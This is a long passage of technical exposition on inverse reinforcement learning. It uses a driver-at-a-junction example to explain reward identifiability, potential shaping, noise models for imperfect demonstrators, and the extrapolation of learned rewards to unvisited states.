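The left side is exactly what shaping adds to the return of a policy with counts ρ. The right side doesn't contain ρ. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, whatever Φ is. (Where episodes end, the end has potential zero.)

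Visitation matching can't distinguish r from its shaped version r′. The methods of the previous section use the reward to compare the learner's return with the demonstrator's, and shaping adds the same amount to both. So the function g(r) that maximum causal entropy IRL minimises has the same value at r and r′. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the likelihood of the demonstrations as flat along the directions in which shaping changes the reward. Better optimisation therefore can't help choose between these rewards. A method that penalises some rewards more than others will settle on one of them, but the penalty determines which.

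Equivalent rewards can look different, as the junction shows. Each row below gives a reward for choosing each road, a reward for each place, and the resulting returns.

| Reward function | For choosing L, R, N | At x, y, z | Return of always L, R, N |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 |
| All reward on the roads | 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 |
| Places reversed | −0.8, 1, 2.8 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.9, 2.8, 3.7 |
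| x and y swapped | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 1.8, 0.9, 2.7 |
| Constant | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 |

All five rewards fit the perfect driver's behaviour. The second and third are shaped versions of the first. The second uses potentials of −1, −2 and −3 at the places, which moves all the reward onto the roads. The third uses potentials of 2, 0 and −2 at the places and 1 at the junction, which reverses the order of the places and raises every return by 1. An analyst who used the third reward to infer where the driver likes to be would conclude that x is the favourite, although the driver never goes there and x is actually the worst of the three places.

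The last two rows are not shaped versions of the true reward, so a perfect demonstrator leaves more than shaping undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much more. For a demonstrator that simply maximises return, with no entropy bonus and no side constraints, the feasible rewards are those of the form

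r(u, a) = Φ(u) − γ Σ P(u′ | u, a) Φ(u′) − c(u, a),

where Φ is any potential and c is a penalty that is never negative and is zero for every action the demonstrator takes. Any such reward fits, since the shaping terms treat all policies alike and the penalties cost the demonstrator nothing. Conversely, if r is feasible, let Φ(u) be the best return obtainable from u. Then c(u, a) is the loss from taking a in u and behaving optimally afterwards, which is never negative and is zero for the choices of an optimal demonstrator.

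At the junction, the true reward has penalties of 1.8 for L and 0.9 for R. Those two numbers are all the driver knows about how the roads compare, but any other non-negative numbers would fit its behaviour just as well.

### What a demonstrator's mistakes reveal

A soft-optimal driver makes mistakes, so at temperature 1 it earns about 2.28 at the junction instead of 2.7. But these mistakes follow a known rule, and they provide information that a perfect driver's counts lack. We can tell that R is better than L because the driver takes it more often, and we can calculate how much better from the ratio.

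Write V(u) for the best sum of return and entropy bonus obtainable from u. Solving the soft planning equations of the previous section for the reward, now at temperature λ, gives

r(u, a) = λ log π(a | u) + V(u) − γ Σ P(u′ | u, a) V(u′).

We can observe the policy but not V, and Cao and colleagues proved that V can be any function. For any function v, if we define r by the formula with v in place of V, the given policy is soft-optimal for r and has v as its value function. This is because r(u, a) + γ Σ P(u′ | u, a) v(u′) equals λ log π(a | u) + v(u). The softened maximum of these values over actions is v(u), because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the soft planning equations, which have only one solution.

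Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy can therefore differ only by potential shaping, with the difference of their value functions as the potential. Kang traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work in econometrics, and Skalse and colleagues proved a version of it in 2022. Setting v to zero gives r(u, a) = λ log π(a | u), which at temperature 1 is the function f obtained from the adversarial discriminator in the previous section. This reward belongs to the same family as the true reward, but an agent that optimises it does not need to plan ahead, because v is zero in every state.

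Cao and colleagues also count how many numbers in the reward remain undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward on states and actions consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so n remain free. In a grid with 16 states and 4 actions, soft-optimal behaviour fixes 48 combinations of the 64 rewards and leaves 16 numbers free, one potential per state. (One of the 16 directions only adds a constant to every reward.) A perfect demonstrator that visits all 16 states and takes one action in each fixes no combination of the rewards. It leaves the 16 potentials undetermined, along with 48 penalties that we know only to be nonnegative.

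At the junction, the first three rewards in the table predict the same choices from a soft-optimal driver at temperature 1. Swapping x and y would exchange the probabilities of L and R, and the constant reward would give each road a probability of one third. Observing a soft-optimal driver therefore rules out the last two rows but can't distinguish among the first three. The driver's choices determine the gaps between the roads' total worth, 0.9 from L to R and another 0.9 from R to N, but not how much of each road's worth comes from the road and how much from the place.

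The analyst needs outside knowledge to close that gap. In the previous section, the analyst could recover the true difference between y and z from a soft-optimal driver's choices because the calculation assumed that all the reward is at the places. The only shaping that keeps it there raises all three places equally, so it leaves that difference unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the general test for rewards built from features: the features identify the reward if and only if no nonzero combination of them is a shaping term.

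Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state. In a bus maintenance model that Kang describes, the cost of replacing an engine is part of the specification, and the other rewards then follow from the observed choices. Fixing one action's reward supplies the one number per state that the choices alone leave undetermined.

However, if the fixed values are only a convention, the resulting reward depends on that convention. Setting the rewards of L and all three places to zero gives 0.9 for R and 1.8 for N, which fits perfectly but gives no sign that the places matter. Some recent estimators also add a rule to select a single reward. For example, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates a least-squares representative of the rewards that fit. Its guarantees concern how fast the estimate approaches that representative, which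 need not be the true reward.

### The assumptions behind identification

Cao and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the temperature. If it is unknown but the same in every state, the loss is small. Assuming a temperature of 2 instead of 1 doubles every gap between the roads, which only changes the units. If the driver is careful at some junctions and careless at others, the loss is larger, because each state then has its own unknown scale. If the driver chooses two roads equally often, the roads could be equally good, or the driver could have been inattentive.

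The theorem also requires every action to have a positive probability, since the logarithm of zero can't be used as a reward. An entropy bonus guarantees this at any temperature above zero, but at low temperatures some actions are still very rare. At a temperature of 0.1, a soft-optimal driver takes R about once in 8,100 trips and L about once in 66 million. We therefore need more data to learn anything about the roads a demonstrator avoids as it gets closer to perfect.

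Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the result depends on entropy specifically, not on just any bonus for randomness. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, it takes them with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88, which determine the gap of 2. If the bonus is replaced with a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared probabilities, the agent always takes the second action, and it would still do so if the first action's reward were anything up to 1.

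Side constraints have a similar effect. Suppose the agent still has the entropy bonus, but a safety rule stops it from taking the second action more than three quarters of the time, and it takes that action exactly that often. An analyst who doesn't know about the rule will infer a gap of log 3, about 1.10, while one who does can conclude only that the gap is at least that large.

The formula for r also contains the discount and the dynamics. Skalse and Abate found that even mild errors in either can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. At the junction, an analyst who put all the reward at the places but used a discount of 0.5 instead of 0.9 would estimate the difference between y and z as 1.8 instead of 1.

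These results first covered finite sets of states and actions, which excludes a car with a continuous position and steering angle. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended them to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus changes on sets of states and actions that soft-optimal agents reach with probability zero. The second kind of change is new, and more data would never expose it. Switching to a different soft-optimal demonstrator in the same environment wouldn't expose it either, because all soft-optimal policies there have the same sets of probability zero.

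### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the feasible rewards differ only by potential shaping and the dynamics stay the same, the ambiguity doesn't affect performance. Shaping preserves the difference in return between any two policies, so an agent that optimises a shaped version of the true reward, even incompletely, is exactly as suboptimal under the true reward as under the shaped one. Skalse and Abate conclude more generally that, under each of the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity causes no problems as long as the reward is used only in the environment where it was inferred.

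Two rewards can both make a perfect demonstrator's policy optimal but differ in which other policies are optimal. Under the constant reward, always taking L is optimal too, and an agent that settles on it earns 0.9. The learned reward therefore has to make the demonstrator's policy strictly better than the alternatives. In Kim and colleagues' geometric description, when a reward lies inside the normal cone, away from its boundary, the only optimal counts are those on the smallest face of the set of achievable counts that contains the demonstrator's counts. For a driver who always takes N, that face is a single corner.

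Even then, the learned reward may identify the best policy but rank the other policies incorrectly. With x and y swapped, N is still strictly best, but a reinforcement learning algorithm that hasn't yet discovered N will choose L over R and earn 0.9 instead of 1.8. This error becomes permanent if the dynamics change and N closes.

So the reply holds for an agent that fully optimises a non-degenerate reward, under the original dynamics, after a perfect demonstration. In those conditions, a copy of the demonstrator's policy would get just as much reward, and there is no better behaviour to extrapolate to. The reply also depends on the shared policy being good. When the demonstrator is imperfect, the policy that all the fitting rewards share is the demonstrator's own, including its mistakes.

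## Why an imperfect demonstrator's true reward is ruled out

If the demonstrator is imperfect, the true reward usually isn't among the rewards that fit, and a visitation-matching method returns some other reward with no sign of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out more generally that a wrong model of behaviour still implies a well-defined reward, but that this reward need not be the agent's own. The driver who takes L four times in five, R once in five and never N shows how this happens.

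### The argument from equal counts

The argument has three premises. A policy's return is the sum of its visitation counts times the rewards, so two policies with equal counts have equal returns under every reward. A matching method returns a reward under which the demonstrator's counts are optimal, or soft-optimal at a temperature the analyst assumes. And the demonstrator is imperfect, so some policy with counts ρ* earns more than the demonstrator under the true reward r*:

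Σ r*(u, a) [ρ*(u, a) − ρ_E(u, a)] > 0.

If the method assumes strict optimality, no policy can outperform the demonstrator under any reward in the feasible reward set, so the same sum must be zero or less for every reward in the set. The sum is positive for the true reward, which therefore lies outside the set. For the driver, the sum is 1.62, which is the driver's suboptimality.

Soft optimality allows the demonstrator to make mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward must be rarer, by a ratio the rule fixes. Each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy at a given temperature, so the true reward fits if and only if the demonstrator's action probabilities match that policy. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. A driver who takes the worst of three roads on most trips is not making random mistakes of this kind, because a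 soft-optimal driver would take the worst road least often.

The premises also explain why, as Brown and colleagues argued in 2019, IRL keeps a learner at the demonstrator's level. By Ho and Ermon's theorem, optimising the learned reward with the assumed entropy bonus reproduces the demonstrator's visitation counts. The learner therefore earns the same true reward as the demonstrator, which is 1.08 here.

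At the junction, the true rewards are 1 at x and 2 at y. If we ignore N and put all the reward at the places, strict optimality forces equal rewards at x and y, because an optimal driver would mix L and R only if they were worth the same. Soft optimality, at temperature 1 as before, makes the reward at x higher than the reward at y by 1.54. This reverses the true order, which is why a learner that drops the entropy bonus does worse than the demonstrator.

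Kim and colleagues describe the same tendency in likelihood-based methods, which give high rewards to frequent actions even when they are suboptimal. Their 2026 experiments compare maximum-entropy IRL with an alternative that assumes no noise model.

### How large the error has to be

An approximately correct reward might still be good enough to beat the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues, in their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, proved a sufficient condition for this. Let e be the largest difference between the true and the learned reward in any state, and let d be the largest difference between the learner's feature expectations and those of the truly optimal policy. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if

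the demonstrator's suboptimality > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

This is easier to satisfy with a poor demonstrator, who leaves more room for improvement. But a reward that makes an imperfect demonstrator strictly optimal can never satisfy it, as a short calculation shows. Let ρ* be the counts of the truly optimal policy and r̂ the learned reward. The demonstrator's suboptimality is

Σ r̂(u, a) [ρ*(u, a) − ρ_E(u, a)] + Σ [r*(u, a) − r̂(u, a)] [ρ*(u, a) − ρ_E(u, a)].

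The first sum is at most zero, because the demonstrator is optimal under r̂. The second is at most e times the total difference between the two sets of counts. Each set adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total difference is at most 2/(1 − γ), and therefore

the demonstrator's suboptimality ≤ 2e / (1 − γ).

The worse the demonstrator, the larger the error in any reward that makes its behaviour optimal. With all three roads back in the example, a reward on the places makes the driver's behaviour optimal if x and y have equal rewards and z's is no higher. The closest such reward to the true values of 1, 2 and 3 assigns 2 to every place, so it is wrong by 1 at both x and z and does not favour any road.

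Failing a sufficient condition doesn't prove that the learner can't improve, however, and there are at least two ways in which it can.

### Improvement by luck and by removing noise

If x and y have equal rewards and z has less, always taking L and always taking R are both optimal under the learned reward. A learning algorithm that happens to settle on R earns a true reward of 1.8, well above the demonstrator's 1.08, while one that settles on L earns 0.9. Even tossing a coin between them earns 1.35 on average. So optimising a reward that fits the demonstrator can lead to better performance than the demonstrator's.

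The same thing can happen in any environment. The counts of a demonstrator that randomises are an average of the counts of deterministic policies, and a reward that makes the average optimal must make each of those policies optimal too. Under the true reward, unless these policies all earn the same, some earn more than the demonstrator and others less. But they all earn the same under the learned reward, so it can't be used to pick out the better ones.

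A different kind of improvement is possible if the demonstrator's errors resemble the assumed noise. A second driver has the opposite habits, taking R with probability 0.8 and L with probability 0.2. This driver is also imperfect, with a return of 1.62. Under soft optimality at temperature 1, the learned reward is now 1.54 higher at y than at x. The true difference is 1, so the learned reward exaggerates the difference but ranks the places correctly. The table shows the true return of a learner that optimises each driver's learned reward at different temperatures, excluding N.

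| Learner's temperature | Probability of the driver's favourite road | Return after learning from the first driver | Return after learning from the second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| 1, as assumed | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

With the second driver, lowering the temperature raises the return from 1.62 to 1.8. Matching can therefore take a learner beyond its demonstrator when the noise is of the assumed kind, as it did with the simulated helicopter in the 2010 experiment by Ziebart and colleagues. With the first driver, the learner does better the less closely it follows the learned reward, and does best when it ignores that reward.

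The second driver is soft-optimal for the choice between L and R at a temperature of 0.65, because exp(0.9/0.65) is about 4. Assuming a temperature of 1 makes the analyst overestimate the true reward gap by a factor of 1.54 but causes no other error. For the first driver, the same calculation gives a temperature of −0.65, which would describe an agent that prefers lower rewards. The analyst can't tell from the counts which driver is which, because the two sets are mirror images.

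There is a general limit on what lowering the temperature can do. The demonstrator's counts maximise return plus λ times entropy under the learned reward, so for any other achievable counts ρ,

Σ r̂(u, a) [ρ(u, a) − ρ_E(u, a)] ≤ λ [H(ρ_E) − H(ρ)].

A policy can therefore outscore the demonstrator under the learned reward only by being less random. This removes the demonstrator's errors if they are occasional slips from the right choice, but if the demonstrator has a consistent bad habit, the learner keeps the habit and drops the occasional good choices. Neither driver ever takes N, so being less random can't lead a learner to the place with the highest reward.

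### How wrong the noise model can be

No one's mistakes follow a formula exactly, so it matters how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inference fails. Skalse and Abate studied this for three behavioural models, meaning rules that determine a policy from a reward. The models were optimality, soft optimality and Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a in state u with probability proportional to exp(Q*(u, a)/λ), where Q*(u, a) is the return from taking a in u and behaving optimally afterwards.

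The two noisy models give the same probabilities at the junction, where there is only one decision, but they can differ in longer tasks. A soft-optimal agent also values the randomness of its later choices. For example, at temperature 1, having ten equally good exits adds ln(10), or about 2.3, to the value of reaching a roundabout. A soft-optimal driver may therefore take the road to the roundabout most often even if a direct road is better, whereas a Boltzmann-rational driver would take the direct road most often.

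The answer depends on what the learned reward has to get right:

| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has positive probability and the likeliest actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | A wrong temperature only |
| Soft optimality | No simple description | A wrong temperature only |

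Boltzmann rationality preserves the optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of its errors. Suppose a third driver takes N with probability 0.7, L with probability 0.2 and R with probability 0.1. The reward learned under the Boltzmann model correctly ranks N first, but it wrongly ranks L above R, because the model assumes that worse mistakes are rarer and this driver's are not.

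However, the best action has to be the most common one in every state, so a single ingrained bad habit breaks the condition. Skalse and Abate mention two systematic ways people differ from the standard models. People tend to discount the future hyperbolically, whereas the models use a constant factor γ per step, and people are often sensitive to risk, whereas the models consider only expected return. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments from 2021, which found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that making the model more accurate reduces them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still describes inference from behaviour as highly brittle when the model is wrong.

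A nearly correct behavioural model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between rewards on a scale that ignores shaping and units, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 means that they are opposites. They proved that a small error in the observed policy guarantees a small error in the reward only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. Neither noisy model has this property, because both are continuous and no continuous behavioural model has it.

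The theorem relies on agents that are nearly indifferent between their options. If the rewards at x and y were 0 and 0.01, a soft-optimal driver at temperature 1 who could choose only L or R would take R with probability 0.502. A slight habit or an unlucky sample might turn this into 0.498. The learned reward would then rank the places in reverse, at a distance of 1 from the true reward, but the driver would lose only 0.009 by choosing the wrong road. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof concerns rewards very close to zero, which they expect to be unlikely, so the theorem is less worrying when the demonstrator has strong preferences.

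Errors about the discount or the dynamics are harder to excuse in this way. However small the error, for some true rewards the learned reward is at a distance of about 0.5 or more, which makes the two nearly unrelated. The terms that potential shaping adds cancel along a path only if the discount is exactly right. If it is slightly wrong, they leave a remainder that grows without limit as the potential grows. This is again a worst case, but if the analyst knows that all the reward is at the places, using a discount of 0.89 instead of 0.9 at the junction changes the inferred gap by about 1%.

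### Dominating the demonstrator instead of matching it

A learner can also avoid the limits of an imperfect demonstrator by not trying to match it. Syed and Schapire observed in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that, under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator "but also almost as badly". Their own method, like Syed and colleagues' 2008 method, requires the engineer to know whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, but not by how much.

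They set the problem up as a game. The learner chooses a random mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent chooses the reward weights w, which must be non-negative and sum to one. The learner's payoff is its lead over the demonstrator under those weights, so the value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of Σᵢ wᵢ [μᵢ(ψ) − μᵢ(E)],

where μᵢ(ψ) and μᵢ(E) are the learner's and the demonstrator's expected totals of feature i. The opponent's best reply is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest. The learner therefore makes its smallest lead as large as possible.

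The value of the game, v*, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the opponent had to choose the weights first. The learner could then answer with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator. If v* is positive, the learner exceeds the demonstrator on every feature instead of matching it, so it earns more whatever the true weights are.

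For example, suppose the rewards at the junction come from two features, speed and scenery, with values 1 and 1 at x, 1 and 3 at y, and 4 and 2 at z. The true reward is half their sum, which gives 1, 2 and 3 as before.

| Policy | Total speed | Total scenery | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| Always R | 0.90 | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| Always N | 3.60 | 1.80 | 2.70 |
| N with probability 0.4, R with probability 0.6 | 1.98 | 2.34 | 2.16 |

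Always taking R gives no lead in speed, and always taking N gives a lead of only 0.54 in scenery. The mixture in the last row leads by 1.08 in both, and no other policy has a larger minimum lead. It earns 2.16, more than the demonstrator earned on average or on its best single trip. The learner uses N even though the demonstrator never did, because the features describe what is at z.

The method still doesn't recover the true reward. The opponent's best weights are ¼ for speed and ¾ for scenery, which make x worth 1 and y and z worth 2.5 each. These weights are the least favourable for the learner and are not an estimate of what the driver wants.

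Syed and Schapire compute the mixture in rounds. The algorithm starts with equal weights, finds the best policy for them, lowers the weights of features on which that policy has larger leads over the demonstrator, and repeats. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. The number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of k, the number of features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k times the logarithm of k.

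The improvement depends entirely on knowing the signs of the features' effects. Syed and Schapire recommend including a negated copy of any feature whose effect is unknown. If the engineer does this for every feature, any lead on a feature becomes a deficit on its copy, the value of the game drops to zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator. The same happens if the features are the visitation counts of x, y and z. Every policy's counts for these places add up to 0.9, so a lead at one place means a deficit at another, and knowing that each place has positive value doesn't help without a way to compare the places.

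Syed and Schapire tested the method in 2007 in a simulator with three lanes of traffic, where the features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's driving | Abbeel and Ng's method | Syed and Schapire's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions a second | Fast, 1.1 collisions a second | Fast, 0.5 collisions a second |
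| Bad on purpose | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events a second | The same as the demonstrator | Medium speed, no collisions, never off the road |
| None | – | – | Medium speed, no collisions, never off the road |

In the last two rows, the method drove just as well with no demonstrator as with the bad one, so the good driving must have come from the engineer's features and not from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues, in their ranking paper, objected that the approach needs hand-made features with the right signs and must repeatedly solve a planning problem. Later methods require other information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations.

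### Can the noise model be learned?

An analyst who doubts the noise model might try to infer both the demonstrator's reward and how the demonstrator chooses actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied whether this is possible. They call a function that turns a reward into a policy a planner. Perfect optimisation, soft optimisation and blind habit are all planners, since a planner includes all of an agent's skill, ignorance and bias. The task is to split an observed policy π into a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

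Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't exclude any reward, and the exclusion of the true reward in the argument above came entirely from assuming a planner. Four ways of splitting up the first driver's choices between L and R illustrate this:

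| How the driver chooses | Rewards at x and y | Better road for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimally at temperature 1 | x higher by 1.54 | L |
| Soft-optimally at temperature 1, but seeking low rewards | y higher by 1.54 | R |
| Optimally, settling ties in favour of L four times in five | Equal | Either |
| By habit, whatever the rewards | Anything | Unknown |

All four predict the driver's counts exactly. The last is the true one, and the second ranks the two places correctly for the wrong reason.

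Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this problem from the ambiguity that a perfect demonstrator leaves. Watching a perfect demonstrator in enough different environments can remove that ambiguity, apart from the choice of units. But a planner that seeks high values of R and one that seeks low values of −R behave identically in every environment, so further observation can't separate them. The possible losses are also large, because for any policy an agent adopts on the demonstrator's behalf, there is a reward under which that policy loses at least half the maximum possible for any policy.

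Scientists often choose among compatible explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives the policy, and this step adds little to the program, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Compatible pairs are also easy to build directly from the policy, π. One combines a planner that always follows π with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that greedily takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

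The other half of the argument is a conjecture, supported by examples, that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complicated. A reasonable account of human planning would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is irrational also differ between cultures, and a person's own judgement can change.

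One objection to this half is that the reasonable pair may be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce the policy, because human behaviour is complicated too. If a planner and a reward really do generate the behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to describe it, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. An argument like the one for this half would also count against using simplicity in physics. We could replace the laws of nature and the initial conditions with a list of everything that ever happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws.

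The objection assumes that people have something like a reward and a planner inside them, but the shortest program for human behaviour may not divide into those two parts. It also does little to rule out reversed pairs, in which both the planner and the reward have their signs changed. Changing the signs adds very little to a program, and the amount depends on the programming language, so program length is a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

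Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to supply "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about what counts as a likely reward or as roughly rational behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice calls in a poker game with a hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. She may want to win money and judge from the probabilities that Bob's hand is worse, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confident play that his hand is better. Her call is consistent with both explanations. Examining how Alice makes the decision could show which is right, but only to someone who already knows which parts of the process represent the cards, Bob's behaviour and the chance of winning.

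A more practical option is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known. Skalse and Abate cite a 2019 study that learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and reported significant practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* returned to the idea in 2025 as a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It describes earlier work that used such tasks to estimate people's temperatures or their beliefs about the dynamics. It also describes a study that used the fact that hitting obstacles is bad to judge drivers' expertise.

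Suppose we watched our first driver at other junctions where we knew the rewards, and the driver took the left road four times in five whatever the rewards were. We would infer a habit, and the true reward would no longer be ruled out. But the trips to x and y would no longer be evidence about which place is better, so learning the planner would remove the error without identifying the true reward. We would also be assuming that the driver behaves the same way where the rewards are unknown.

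Mistaken beliefs create a similar problem. A driver who thinks that N is closed behaves just like one who knows it is open and dislikes z. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's reward, discount and beliefs about the dynamics without further restrictions. With the wrong restrictions, the estimated rewards will be wrong even if the model fits the behaviour perfectly. When the reward is known, we can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. For instance, if we assume that a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, we can use their choices to learn what they believe about the chances of winning.

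## Rewards for states and actions the demonstrator never visited

The driver in our example passes the junction on every trip but never takes N, so the demonstrations include neither that choice nor anything beyond it. Suppose for the moment that z isn't the end of the trip, and that one road leads from there to a beach and another to a quarry. The driver's choice not to take N is some evidence about N, if the driver knew about it. But the driver never had to choose between the two roads at z, so we have no evidence about whether the beach is better than the quarry.

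### A rejected road and an unseen choice

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, worked out what strict optimality implies in each case, for a demonstrator that always takes the same action in a given state. A reward fits exactly when the demonstrator's action is at least as good as any other in every state it visits. What would be optimal in the other states doesn't matter. If a driver always takes L and all the reward is at the places, the condition for N is

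r(z) + 0.9 · max{r(beach), r(quarry)} ≤ r(x).

This is only an upper bound, so N may be slightly worse than L or disastrous. The bound also applies only to the whole trip beyond the junction. If r(x) is 1, the beach could be worth 100, provided that r(z) is −89 or lower. The condition does not compare the beach with the quarry. Even the upper bound does not apply to an island that no road or bridge reaches, so its reward could take any value.

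Under soft optimality, matching the demonstrator's visitation counts pushes the total worth of N towards minus infinity. The method can assign that whole penalty to taking N, so z, the beach and the quarry can have any rewards.

Both results assume that the analyst knows where N leads. An analyst who has only the driver's own trips doesn't know this, and Lazzati and colleagues proved that even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine the feasible reward set. They proposed two substitutes that the data can determine. One is the set of rewards that fit the driver's behavior wherever the untried actions lead, and the other is the larger set of rewards that fit it for at least one possibility of where those actions lead.

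The cautious set is nearly useless here. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) explains that when all the data come from a demonstrator that doesn't randomise, the set contains only rewards under which the demonstrator's action has the highest immediate reward in every state it visits. Suppose a perfect driver always takes N despite its toll of 0.5, because N still earns 2.2. The true reward is not in the cautious set, because the data don't rule out that L might lead to z without a toll. In the visited states, an agent that optimises a reward from this set can just take the action with the highest immediate reward, which amounts to copying the demonstrator.

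### Zeros from small samples

With a finite number of demonstrations, most zero counts don't mean that the demonstrator would never visit that state or take that action. One experiment described below uses 100 demonstrations of a robot arm with seven joints. Each demonstration is at most 20 steps long, so the data contain at most 2,000 positions. If we divide the range of each joint into only ten parts, the arm has ten million possible positions, so at least 99.98% of them have an estimated count of zero.

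Exact matching treats these zeros as targets. Suppose a driver takes N once in 50 trips, and we record 30 trips. The chance that none of them includes N is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. In that case, exact matching produces a learner that never goes to z, although the driver sometimes does.

When the dynamics are random, the estimated visitation counts may not match those of any policy. For example, if a driver always takes a road that ends at x or y with equal probability, two of three recorded trips might end at x. No policy produces that two-to-one split on average, so a method that requires an exact match will raise the reward at x relative to y without limit. The regulariser that Ho and Ermon added avoids such problems, but it also helps determine the rewards for unvisited states and actions.

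### How the regulariser and the reward class fill the gap

Maximum causal entropy IRL minimises a function g(r) whose slope in each reward is the learner's visitation count minus the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's count at z is zero, so lowering r(z) always reduces g(r), and something other than g must stop r(z) from falling indefinitely.

One option is to add a penalty of c/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

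r(u, a) = [ρ_E(u, a) − ρ(u, a)] / c,

so the reward of anything the demonstrator never visits is minus the learner's count divided by c. It can't be positive. Solving this for our original driver, with z once more the end of the trip and all the reward at the places, gives the following values.

| Penalty weight c | Reward at x | Reward at y | Reward at z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −0.16 | −0.95 |
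| 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.28 | −2.09 |
| Approaching 0 | Higher than y by 1.54 | – | Falls without limit |

As the penalty weakens, the reward gap between x and y converges to a value that reflects the driver's choices, but the reward at z does not converge, and any number given for it reflects the analyst's choice of c.

The other option is to restrict the rewards that the method may consider, as in the earlier example where the reward is a weight w times a single feature, worth 1 at x, 2 at y and 3 at z. The driver's average feature is 1.2. With t = exp(0.9w), the condition for matching it is

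(1 + 2t + 3t²) / (1 + t + t²) = 1.2, or 1.8t² + 0.8t − 0.2 = 0.

The positive solution is t = 0.178, which gives w = −1.92, although the true weight is 1. The learned rewards are therefore −1.92 at x, −3.83 at y and −5.75 at z. This reward extrapolates beyond the demonstrations to z, and would also assign a value to a place with a feature of 4 or 40. But it extrapolates in the wrong direction, because the assumption of a single weight extends the driver's apparent dislike of the feature to places the driver has never seen. A ranking that puts trips to y above trips to x would reverse the sign of w.

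The driver's preference for x over y only partly explains the negative weight. We can see this by repeating the calculation for the second driver in the previous section, who takes R four times in five and L once, and by leaving N out of the options.

| Driver | Roads the analyst counts as options | Learned weight | Learned reward at z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly L | L, R, N | −1.92 | −5.75 |
| Mostly L | L, R | −1.54 | −4.62 |
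| Mostly R | L, R, N | −0.34 | −1.02 |
| Mostly R | L, R | 1.54 | 4.62 |

The driver who mostly takes R ranks x and y correctly but still gets a negative weight if N counts as an option. A positive weight requires an average feature value above the random chooser's 2, which a driver who never takes N can't achieve. Whether the reward extrapolates correctly to z therefore depends on whether the analyst believes the driver knew about N, and the analyst can't tell that from the visitation counts.

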